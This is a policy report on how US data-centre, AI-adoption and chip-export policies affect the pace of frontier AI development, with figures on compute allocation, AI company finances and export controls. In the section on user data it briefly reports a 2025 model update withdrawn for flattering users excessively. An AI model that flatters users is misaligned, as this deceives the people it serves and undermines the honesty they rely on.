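The leading AI companies spend much more than 30 per cent of their compute budgets on research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, which puts the research share at 60 per cent. Minimax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies with few customers to serve, published accounts when they went public. On Epoch AI's figures, Minimax spent 79 per cent of its compute budget on research in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent 95 per cent in the first half of the year.

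*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, collects further estimates. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025. Anthropic seems to have moved in the opposite direction. According to its IPO filing, paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put total compute spending for that half-year at $8.9 billion. The remaining 73 per cent or more includes free users and the company's own everyday use of its models, so not all of it was research.

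When a company already gives research a high share of its compute, the same amount of new compute is a smaller proportional increase. In the worked example, if all 20 new units go to research, the pace rises by 18 per cent for a company that already gives research half its compute, and by 13 per cent for one that gives it 73 per cent. But a company with a high research share is also more likely to use new compute for research. Gan notes that Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and itself "first and foremost a research lab", and has said that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. Gan infers that Anthropic turns away some paying customers to keep compute for research. If so, a new data centre is unlikely to go entirely to customers, even if its owner announced it for that purpose.

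Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If those five took half of all new capacity and used 60 per cent of that share for research, 30 per cent of the new capacity would go to frontier research. The illustrative figure is therefore too low for a leading company but reasonable for a national programme that isn't aimed at particular companies. It may soon be too low for such a programme too, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world.

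Governments could find out more than they do about how much of the electricity goes into developing better models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. If all the companies in federally supported data centres did the same, officials would have that figure.

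### Whether companies would have built it anyway

AI companies have so much money that tax breaks matter little to them. A company that plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute will not cancel a data centre for lack of one. Permits and grid connections are harder to get with money, so government help with those can matter more. (The next section covers the sales and investment that pay for this spending.)

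In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found $213.8 billion of commitments in Anthropic's revised filing that one side can end or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. Only $4.3 billion of that falls before October 2027. Faster approvals could therefore affect when a large part of Anthropic's compute arrives, but mostly from late 2027 onwards, and they would not help a supplier that failed to raise the money.

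In the meantime Anthropic rents short-term compute at higher prices, some of it from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors put the cost at $5.0 billion for one quarter. A company that pays so much to avoid waiting would presumably use new capacity as soon as it opened. That supports the view that the programme would speed up research if it delivered compute sooner. Renting from SpaceX doesn't add to the world's supply of compute, though, to the extent that SpaceX already had the chips.

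#### Power or chips

A data centre needs electricity, processors and memory chips, and when one is short, extra supplies of the others are useless. Suppose that factories can make enough processors and memory this year to fill 12 gigawatts of data centres, but the grid can connect only 10. A programme that connects 2 more gigawatts then raises working capacity by a fifth. If it connects 5 more, 3 of those gigawatts go unused. If the grid could already have connected 14, the programme adds nothing, because there are only enough chips for 12.

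IFP and FAI both treated power as the main obstacle in the United States. FAI noted that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while American electricity generation had hardly grown since 2008. The plan dates the stagnation of American energy capacity to the 1970s, which is wrong for electricity, since output roughly doubled between the mid-1970s and 2008.

China's experience also shows that electricity adds little computing capacity without chips. FAI thought that China, with its easier access to energy, might well have taken the lead in AI if the United States had not restricted chip sales. Hyams's estimate that Chinese companies own 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity is consistent with that view. China seems to have been short of chips and the United States short of power, so it is plausible that new power stations would add computing capacity in America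 when they did not in China.

New American power stations would not necessarily add compute worldwide. If chip factories are already working at full capacity, a processor that cannot get electricity in Virginia may go to Norway or the Persian Gulf. The power stations would then only move computing between countries, as a subsidy does when it draws a data centre from the Gulf to Texas, unless the chips would otherwise have waited in a warehouse or gone to a company that does less research. The programme adds most to the pace of AI development if power is short everywhere that chips could go.

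#### When cheaper electricity makes no difference

Gui and Dai, who study business operations, examined how electricity affects a company's decision about how capable an AI model to build. In their theoretical model, a government first decides how much renewable capacity to provide for AI. A developer then chooses a level of capability between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow. More capable AI models earn more but need more energy, and the outcome depends on whether earnings or energy needs grow faster as capability increases.

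If earnings grow at least as fast as energy use, the developer tends to build at the frontier. When clean power is scarce and fossil power is expensive, it may build nothing, or only as much as the clean supply allows. Past a certain threshold, it goes straight to the frontier and covers the shortfall with fossil power. Beyond that point, extra renewable capacity reduces emissions but doesn't affect the scale of AI. If energy use grows faster than earnings, the developer is more cautious, and there is a middle range in which each addition to the clean supply leads to a more capable model.

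The paper's American case belongs to the first type. Frontier capability is worth about $109 billion there and takes 326 terawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $29 billion at the assumed price for ordinary grid power of $88 per megawatt-hour. The developer therefore goes to the frontier even without renewable power. If the government cut the electricity price by a fifth, the developer would save about $6 billion and build the same model. Renewable supply would affect the model's scale only if the price of fossil power almost quadrupled, making the electricity bill roughly equal to the model's value. In the case based on the European Union, by contrast, capability stops at 0.585 because energy costs too much.

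Gui and Dai used only three yearly observations per region to estimate how fast earnings grow, and they warn that other methods can reverse the results for China and Europe, but not for the United States. A more serious limitation for this report is that their model assumes the developer can always get fossil power from the grid. They acknowledge that real data centres have to queue for a connection.

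The model is therefore good evidence about the effect of electricity prices, but it provides little evidence about the effect of waiting for electricity. Cheaper power would do little to speed up American AI companies, because they can afford expensive power. Getting electricity sooner could speed them up, as in the example where all compute arrives three months early. The Action Plan's measures to shorten queues and permitting matter more for the pace of AI than any that lower electricity bills.

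### The effect on a later agreement to slow down

More compute today could also make it harder to restrain AI later. Gan studies an agreement in which two rival countries stop improving their frontier models but continue safety research. One country is six months behind the other. If it secretly broke the agreement on the first day, it would take 12 months, rather than six, to catch up with the leader's frozen models, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

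The agreement stops research on better models, but both countries go on installing chips. The later a secret programme started, the more compute it would therefore have. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it started after one year, and in 5.7 months if it started after two. The gap between the countries' models looks the same throughout, but the leading country has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond.

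Inspections can make up for this, but they are costly. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for an open race, and 3.2 for cheating without being caught in time. A country that is caught ends up in the race and gets 1.0. To make cheating no better than cooperating, inspectors need a 32 per cent chance of catching it, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. They must inspect more intensively to reach that chance when they have less time. But neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's figure for the cost, inspections become too expensive when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the agreement.

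If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, that date comes earlier, in month 10.9. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If instead both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it, the agreement can last until month 25.5, because cooperation is then safer and worth more. Gan chose the payoffs and the inspection cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, and the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

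A new American data centre does not necessarily shorten a future agreement. In Gan's main example, time runs out because the follower's compute grows, and building in the United States doesn't by itself speed up a secret programme in China. American construction matters if China builds more in response, and because the United States could cheat. In one variant, Gan also counts the leader's growing compute and assumes that a secret advance becomes decisive once it equals the progress made in the first 12 months of full-speed research. The agreement then lasts only until month 12.4.

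Compute that piles up during a pause would also make the restart more abrupt. If a company's compute doubled every six months, it would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. By the formula, the company would resume research at four times its old pace.

Negotiators could avoid much of this by limiting new chips as well as research, since in Gan's model the catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows. Large sites might even help them, because a 5-gigawatt cluster is hard to hide from inspectors. But the government would have to ask companies to stop after years of telling them to build as fast as possible.

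### The four questions

The plan aims for "AI dominance", victory in a race, and a reliable and affordable grid. It says America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and its first part is titled "Accelerate AI Innovation". These aims cover developing more capable AI as well as deploying it, although the plan also says that slow adoption holds AI back more than any lack of models does. FAI called more directly for "accelerating the development and diffusion of AI technologies". Officials who share that aim are accelerationists under the strict definition. Others may share it only because of the race argument, and a county commissioner who votes for a data centre to raise money for schools need not share it at all.

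The programme could speed up the development of AI capabilities, mainly by making data centre capacity available sooner. Research benefits if a grid connection or permit comes earlier, an AI company gets the capacity, and the company uses part of it to develop models.

The weakest part of the case that the programme speeds AI up is the estimate of how much would have happened without it. Suppose power and chips are equally likely to be the limit. If power is the limit, the programme brings all compute forward by three months, and if chips are, it changes nothing. The expected saving on Gan's 18-month stretch is then a little under one month. Someone who thinks companies would have found their own gas turbines would put the saving at a week or two, while someone who thinks the grid would have stopped growth altogether would put it much higher. The critics' claim that the programme is reckless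 and the supporters' claim that it is vital to national survival both depend on the effect being large.

The Action Plan contains little that would slow capability development. Its research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems could make them safer, but doesn't take compute away from other research. Large customers that reduce their consumption when the grid is short of power lose some hours of computing, but this lets the grid connect more data centres. IFP's security condition might have slowed development, because IFP itself argues that companies avoid strict security for fear of falling behind.

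Under the formula, a company that gives half its compute to research would have to cut that share to just under 42 per cent to cancel the effect of 20 per cent more compute, and use the rest for customers or safety work. The government could make such a limit a condition of granting federal land or a faster permit, but the Action Plan leaves that decision to the companies.

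## How sales of AI pay for the next models

Anthropic and OpenAI each use the same budget to sell current models and build new ones. Their finances are therefore a good test of whether a country can speed up AI deployment without speeding up capability development. The way governments promote the use of AI suggests that it can, because they usually talk about hospitals, banks and small firms rather than AI laboratories.

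### What customers pay for

Anthropic set out its finances in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November before a planned public sale of shares. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. The table uses figures from the filing collected in *Anthropic*, Sacra's company profile for investors. The compute costs for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

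| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | –$1.7bn |
| April to June | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | +$1.0bn |
| July to September | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | –$0.6bn |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term compute and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, the company had an operating margin of 15 per cent, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The loss therefore does not mean that serving customers costs more than they pay.

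Serving customers costs Anthropic much less than they pay. In the first half of the year, paying customers brought in $16.3 billion and accounted for at most 27 per cent of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill. That is at most $2.4 billion, or 15 cents for each dollar of sales. In the same six months, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development, or 60 cents for each dollar of sales, which R&D World noted was more than Merck or Eli Lilly spent.

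Anthropic's customers now pay for its research. Over the first nine months of 2026, its operations, including research, brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

OpenAI still depends on investors. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so sales covered a little less than half of its costs. But its sales are growing fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts its annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier.

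#### What an extra dollar of sales does

These totals show who pays for research, but a policy that promotes AI adoption only adds to existing sales. Would Anthropic do more research if it sold a little more?

The company probably won't run short of money within the next year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and $69.8 billion of its spending commitments fall due within twelve months. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

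Sales matter more for later years. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $447 billion of this falls before 2031, three times what the company has available now. Its customers have contractually promised only $13.8 billion in revenue that it has not yet earned. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay for its compute while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic can keep its spending commitments only if sales continue to grow or investors believe that they will.

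Rising sales have already made it cheaper to raise money from investors. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion by selling about 8 per cent of the company, and in May it raised $65 billion for about 7 per cent. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, which must have helped, though investors may also have been paying for what they expected future models to do. Investors will also fund research at a company with few customers, as they did at Minimax and Z.ai, but probably not with hundreds of billions of dollars.

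### Competition for customers

Selling AI also gives a company a reason to develop better models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. Many businesses have accounts with both Anthropic and OpenAI and move their work to whichever has the better model for the job. A company that stopped releasing new models while its rivals continued would soon lose many customers.

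In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, industry commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. In this reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest as well as profit. This gives them some legal room to accept slower growth, but it would not stop customers from leaving.

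This pressure comes from rivalry between companies, and would be weaker if they all slowed down together. If every company released new models half as often, each model would stay competitive longer and earn more before its replacement arrived. Total sales might still grow more slowly, because some customers buy only once a model can do a new job.

### Data from users

Users have sometimes supplied the data for a large improvement. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected prompts that customers had submitted to early models, paid people to write good answers and rank the models' attempts, and trained new models on the results. Human judges preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

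More feedback does not always make a better model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably one of the causes.

Today, AI sales probably contribute less to the next models through user data than through revenue. By default, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on what business customers send. Anthropic gets 79 per cent of its revenue from usage-based charges, mostly paid by businesses and developers. A bank that doubles its use of Claude therefore sends Anthropic more money but little new training data. AI companies can also train models on programming problems that a computer marks automatically, which requires no users.

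### Demand for larger data centres

A company that wants to build a data centre needs a tenant who will pay for years. Growing sales make AI companies credible tenants, and their contracts help the builders borrow. Anthropic's commitments run as far as 2045. Its commitment to Google's cloud service alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between its two filings. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) put OpenAI's compute plans at $750 billion.

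These contracts could also speed up research if demand is lower than expected. Suppose a company rents 100 units of compute, expecting to use 70 for customers and 30 for research, but customers need only 50. The company has to pay for the other 20 anyway. If it gives those 20 to its researchers, they have 50 units instead of 30, and by Gan's square-root formula the pace of research rises by 29 per cent. The company would have less money for compute later, so the boost might not last.

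Some contracts are easier to cancel. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic cancelled, SpaceX could use the chips for its own AI models or rent them to another AI company.

### Coding agents that speed up research

AI companies sell coding agents, programs that can write, run and correct software with little supervision, and their own researchers use them too. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated what share of the research tasks its staff gave to agents the agents completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October.

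The agents were much better at some kinds of work than others, hence the "jagged frontier" of the title. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

Doubling the success rate can more than double the net time saved. Suppose a researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks and spends half an hour (an invented figure) checking each result. At the March rate, the agents save 6.9 hours of work and the checking takes 5, for a net gain of 1.9 hours. At the October rate, the net gain is 8.8 hours, more than four times as much. OpenAI's figures don't show how much faster its models improved as a result. If researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents get better, the rise in the success rate understates the agents' progress.

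METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, and thought that much of the increase came from AI itself. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Outsiders cannot check much of its reasoning. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that the information could speed up other AI developers.

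Anthropic's amended filing similarly warns investors that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules.

#### Agents or compute

If AI agents were responsible for nearly all of the faster progress, revenue would matter less, because a company could speed up without buying many more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half once the growth in research compute is taken into account. The argument uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

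software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and by AI. If agents double the amount of labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by only 46 per cent, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. If compute doubles too, the pace doubles. Doubling the pace with labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli expects a company with good agents to buy more research compute, because each chip becomes more useful when there are more ideas to test.

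If that is right, agents make sales more important to research. They give the company a reason to buy more compute, and customers provide the money. Tadepalli concludes that the result favours rules restricting research compute.

#### Whether this counts as deployment

A company can use agents in its own research without selling them. A government programme that persuades hospitals to use AI does not directly help OpenAI's researchers write code. Sales of coding agents help pay for better ones, and outside programmers find faults that a company's own staff might miss. Agents can also speed up other companies' work on the inputs to AI, such as chip design. But AI companies would get most of the research speed-up from agents even if they kept them to themselves, provided they could still raise the money.

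### Customers and researchers compete for chips

The strongest reason to think deployment might slow research is that both need chips. An OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of AI each day, which takes up capacity that the company could otherwise sell.

OpenAI's total spending on compute grew from 2024 to 2025, while the share going to research fell from about three quarters to about half. If the total tripled, in line with You's estimate, researchers got about twice as much compute despite their smaller share. They would have had still more if OpenAI had tripled its spending without having to serve so many customers, but it is hard to see who would have paid for that.

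Anthropic shows even less sign of crowding out. It sold more than three times as much in the first half of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, yet the upper limit on paying customers' share of its compute fell from 38 to 27 per cent.

Better hardware eases the competition between customers and researchers for chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A company whose capacity grew at these rates could serve 4.6 times as much agent work without giving customers a larger share of its chips. Customers would cut into researchers' share only if demand grew faster than that.

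A laboratory with more revenue can still get more computing power for research during a chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that other users hold more than half of the world's AI compute, and the laboratory can outbid them even in a year when chip factories cannot increase production.

### Faults and public pressure

Wide use exposes faults, and fixing some of them costs a company money. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, so stricter enforcement would reduce the money available for research. Other fixes make the model more reliable, so it sells better.

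Faults can also lead to public pressure for new laws, and Sacra lists regulatory restrictions and political backlash among the risks to Anthropic's business. A law that bars chatbots from encouraging self-harm may do a lot of good, but it slows research only if it reduces the company's sales or takes up staff time. A limit on training runs would slow research directly. Wide deployment could help build support for such a limit, as Leicht expects, but it also creates opponents. Anthropic has about 40 million smaller customers and more than 11,900 that each spend at least $100,000 a year. Many of them may resist a rule that they think will make their tools worse or more expensive, even if it doesn't affect existing models.

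### What government adoption programmes add

The American AI Action Plan aims to spread AI through government and industry. It directs agencies to give every employee whose work could benefit access to frontier language models and training in how to use them. It also proposes tax-free AI training for private-sector workers and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out AI under relaxed rules. An official could support all of this without wanting better models, for example to shorten the queue for veterans' benefits.

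These programmes could speed up capability development mainly by adding to AI companies' sales, but purchases for civilian agencies are too small to matter much. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's buying agency, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would offer their chatbots to agencies for $1 for a year, so the companies were largely paying for the adoption themselves. If the government instead bought each of its roughly two million civilian employees one of Anthropic's premium team seats at $100 a month, it would spend $2.4 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, and that figure had grown by $2.4 billion about every eight days so far that year.

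Even if the companies increased their research compute in proportion to the extra sales, research would speed up by about 1 per cent under Gan's formula. That would shorten Gan's 18-month stretch by about four days. The saving is less than 1 per cent of the 18 months because compute keeps growing, so the days saved come at the end, when each day of research achieves the most.

Training could reach more people. If a programme led ten million workers to buy $20 monthly subscriptions, it would also bring in $2.4 billion a year. Rules and payments that cover whole industries could have a larger effect. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, spends more than $1 trillion a year. If 1 per cent of that went on AI, it would be more than $10 billion, about a tenth of the two companies' combined revenue. Software firms that sell to hospitals would keep much of the money,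 but if all of it reached the model companies, the same calculation gives a saving of about two weeks.

Much of this adoption would happen without government help. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, and the consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. A worker who takes a subsidised course may already have a subscription, and a hospital might buy an AI scribe a year later even if Medicare's rules stayed the same. The true effects are therefore smaller than these estimates, perhaps much smaller.

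The adoption measures in the Action Plan contain no significant offset. A government could create one by buying only from companies that limit the share of compute they spend on frontier research, which resembles the proposals in a later section to move compute from research to use. It could also ask agencies to use models whose weights anyone can download, so that most of the money would go to the firm running the model and little to a frontier laboratory. American firms already offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 in this way. But a government that promotes AI to strengthen its own industry is unlikely to choose a Chinese model for its civil servants, or to direct its spending away from the companies it wants to win.

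## Exports of AI chips and models

Governments can also help AI companies find customers abroad. In January 2025 the American government limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, and by July it was offering to help finance chip sales abroad. It meant both policies to secure American leadership in AI, the first by restricting chip exports and the second by promoting them.

### From limits to promotion

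The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last week in office. It sorted countries into three tiers, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Eighteen close allies and chip-making partners could buy as many advanced chips as they wanted. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. The rest, including Switzerland, India and Saudi Arabia, each had a quota for 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts that quota at 790 million points of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of computing speed. This was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time. Faster chips used up more of the quota, so it would have covered only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

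A company in a quota country could get a larger allowance, up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, if it met strict security conditions. American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build in these countries had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one quota country. CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably put it over the 7 per cent limit. The framework also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, unless the developer had made them public. It was meant to keep the quota countries at least a generation behind the frontier and leave fewer spare chips for smugglers to take to China.

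Brookings objected to the AI diffusion rule in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. CSIS feared that countries with a quota would build a cheaper AI industry of their own or turn to Chinese models that anyone can download. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, had opposed the rule from the start and welcomed its repeal as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

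The repeal came on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave the burden on American companies as one reason and the offence to dozens of "second-tier" countries as another. (BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports.)

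That same month President Trump announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the Emirati agreement included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The framework's standard quota would have allowed 50,000 over three years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

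The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made promoting AI exports general policy. It called for exporting all the layers of American AI technology (chips, models, software and applications) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Trump signed an order the same day setting up the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages, such as a data centre with its chips, a language model and software for a foreign health service. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and the winning groups get diplomatic help and access to federal loans and guarantees.

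### Sales to China and the remaining controls

Policy on China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

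The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed in November that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and that BIS had approved 879,868 of them by 11 May. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reported that Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000, although the Pentagon lists all three as having ties to the Chinese military. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so the approvals came to more than 17 times the quota the Diffusion Framework would have given Switzerland. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200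 sales faster.

Companies shipped far fewer chips than BIS approved. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each H200 cost about $25,000, the price CSIS assumed for an H100, Nvidia sold about 96,000 chips.

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting them in Malaysia or Singapore. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that in May 2026 BIS confirmed that the most advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever the buyer is. This did not cover data centres that had other owners but rented to Chinese companies. Such rentals became a scandal in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid allegations of an affair with an executive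 at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American officials were already investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes the rule that followed within days.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The rule also restored an older licence requirement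 for many countries, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and formally removed most of the Diffusion Framework, 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. Huamani and Rugaber quote the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

### Market share or compute

The Action Plan argues for exports on the grounds that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Engineers who learn to program Nvidia's chips write software for them, which makes it easier for their employers to buy Nvidia chips again. The plan also warns that countries unable to buy American technology will turn to America's rivals. David Sacks argued in May 2025 that a country wins by spreading a technology fastest and building the largest network of partners.

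In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a security think tank's commentary on the plan, Vivek Chilukuri argued that the plan's promise of American "dominance" gives foreign governments another reason to look for other suppliers. These governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

Egan, who also works at CNAS, supports exports on conditions, in work funded by Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). The most capable models would be trained only in the United States and its closest allies, and other partners would get enough compute to run good models but not to build the best ones. Egan also wants stronger enforcement against smuggling and security rules for data centres in the Gulf. The argument is partly about electricity, because American permits are slow while Gulf states have money, spare energy and few regulatory obstacles. Those states might build very large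 data centres whether or not the United States takes part. A 5-gigawatt campus fits Egan's plan poorly, however, because it is as large as the training clusters that the Institute for Progress wanted the United States to build for its own frontier models.

In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) accepts the government's goal of beating China for the sake of argument, but contends that exports work against it. Mowshowitz argues that whoever has the most compute when AI surpasses human abilities will win, and that Nvidia's market share has little to do with that. America's lead in making chips matters because it lets America have the chips, so selling them to protect that lead defeats its purpose. Mowshowitz doubts that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates are reliable allies, and expects chips sold to Malaysia to end up in Chinese hands. If companies could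 not find other buyers, Mowshowitz suggests, the American government could buy the chips and lend them to universities. Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares, so this advice runs against the author's financial interest.

Egan and Mowshowitz agree on some points. Mowshowitz would have moved the remaining NATO members into the top tier, and both want tight controls on China. They disagree mainly about the Gulf, where Egan trusts contracts and inspections to keep the chips under American control and Mowshowitz does not.

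### Chinese models in American companies

Evidence from the United States suggests that countries that buy American chips won't necessarily go on to use American models, contrary to the plan's argument about ecosystems. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November 2026. The report is about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These companies, which include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, chose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work.

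These companies can use any American model, and they probably run the Chinese ones on American chips. A foreign ministry that buys a data centre full of Nvidia processors could also run Chinese models on them. Exporting chips therefore doesn't guarantee a market for American models, and neither does having the best model if a cheaper one is good enough.

The chairmen warned that removing Chinese models later would take years, which suggests that early sales have lasting effects. But Mowshowitz thinks users can mostly switch models at will. Some businesses already move work between Anthropic and OpenAI, though a company that has retrained a downloaded model on its own data has more to redo when it switches.

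The chairmen, who regard the trend as a security risk, recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and building up American open models. Stronger American open models could attract users, but they would also affect the pace of AI development. A Chinese laboratory can download an American open model as easily as Airbnb can download a Chinese one, and build its own research on it. Open models also earn their developers less, so a country might lead this market without raising much money for its next models.

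### A fixed supply of chips

Mowshowitz argues that Nvidia can sell all its chips in Western countries at a profit. If so, each exported chip is one that an American buyer would have bought. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the world has 100 units of compute and American companies would use all of it, including 30 units for research. If the government then allows exports of 20 units, American companies keep 80 and still use 30 per cent, or 24 units, for research. Total research then depends on who buys the other 20 units.

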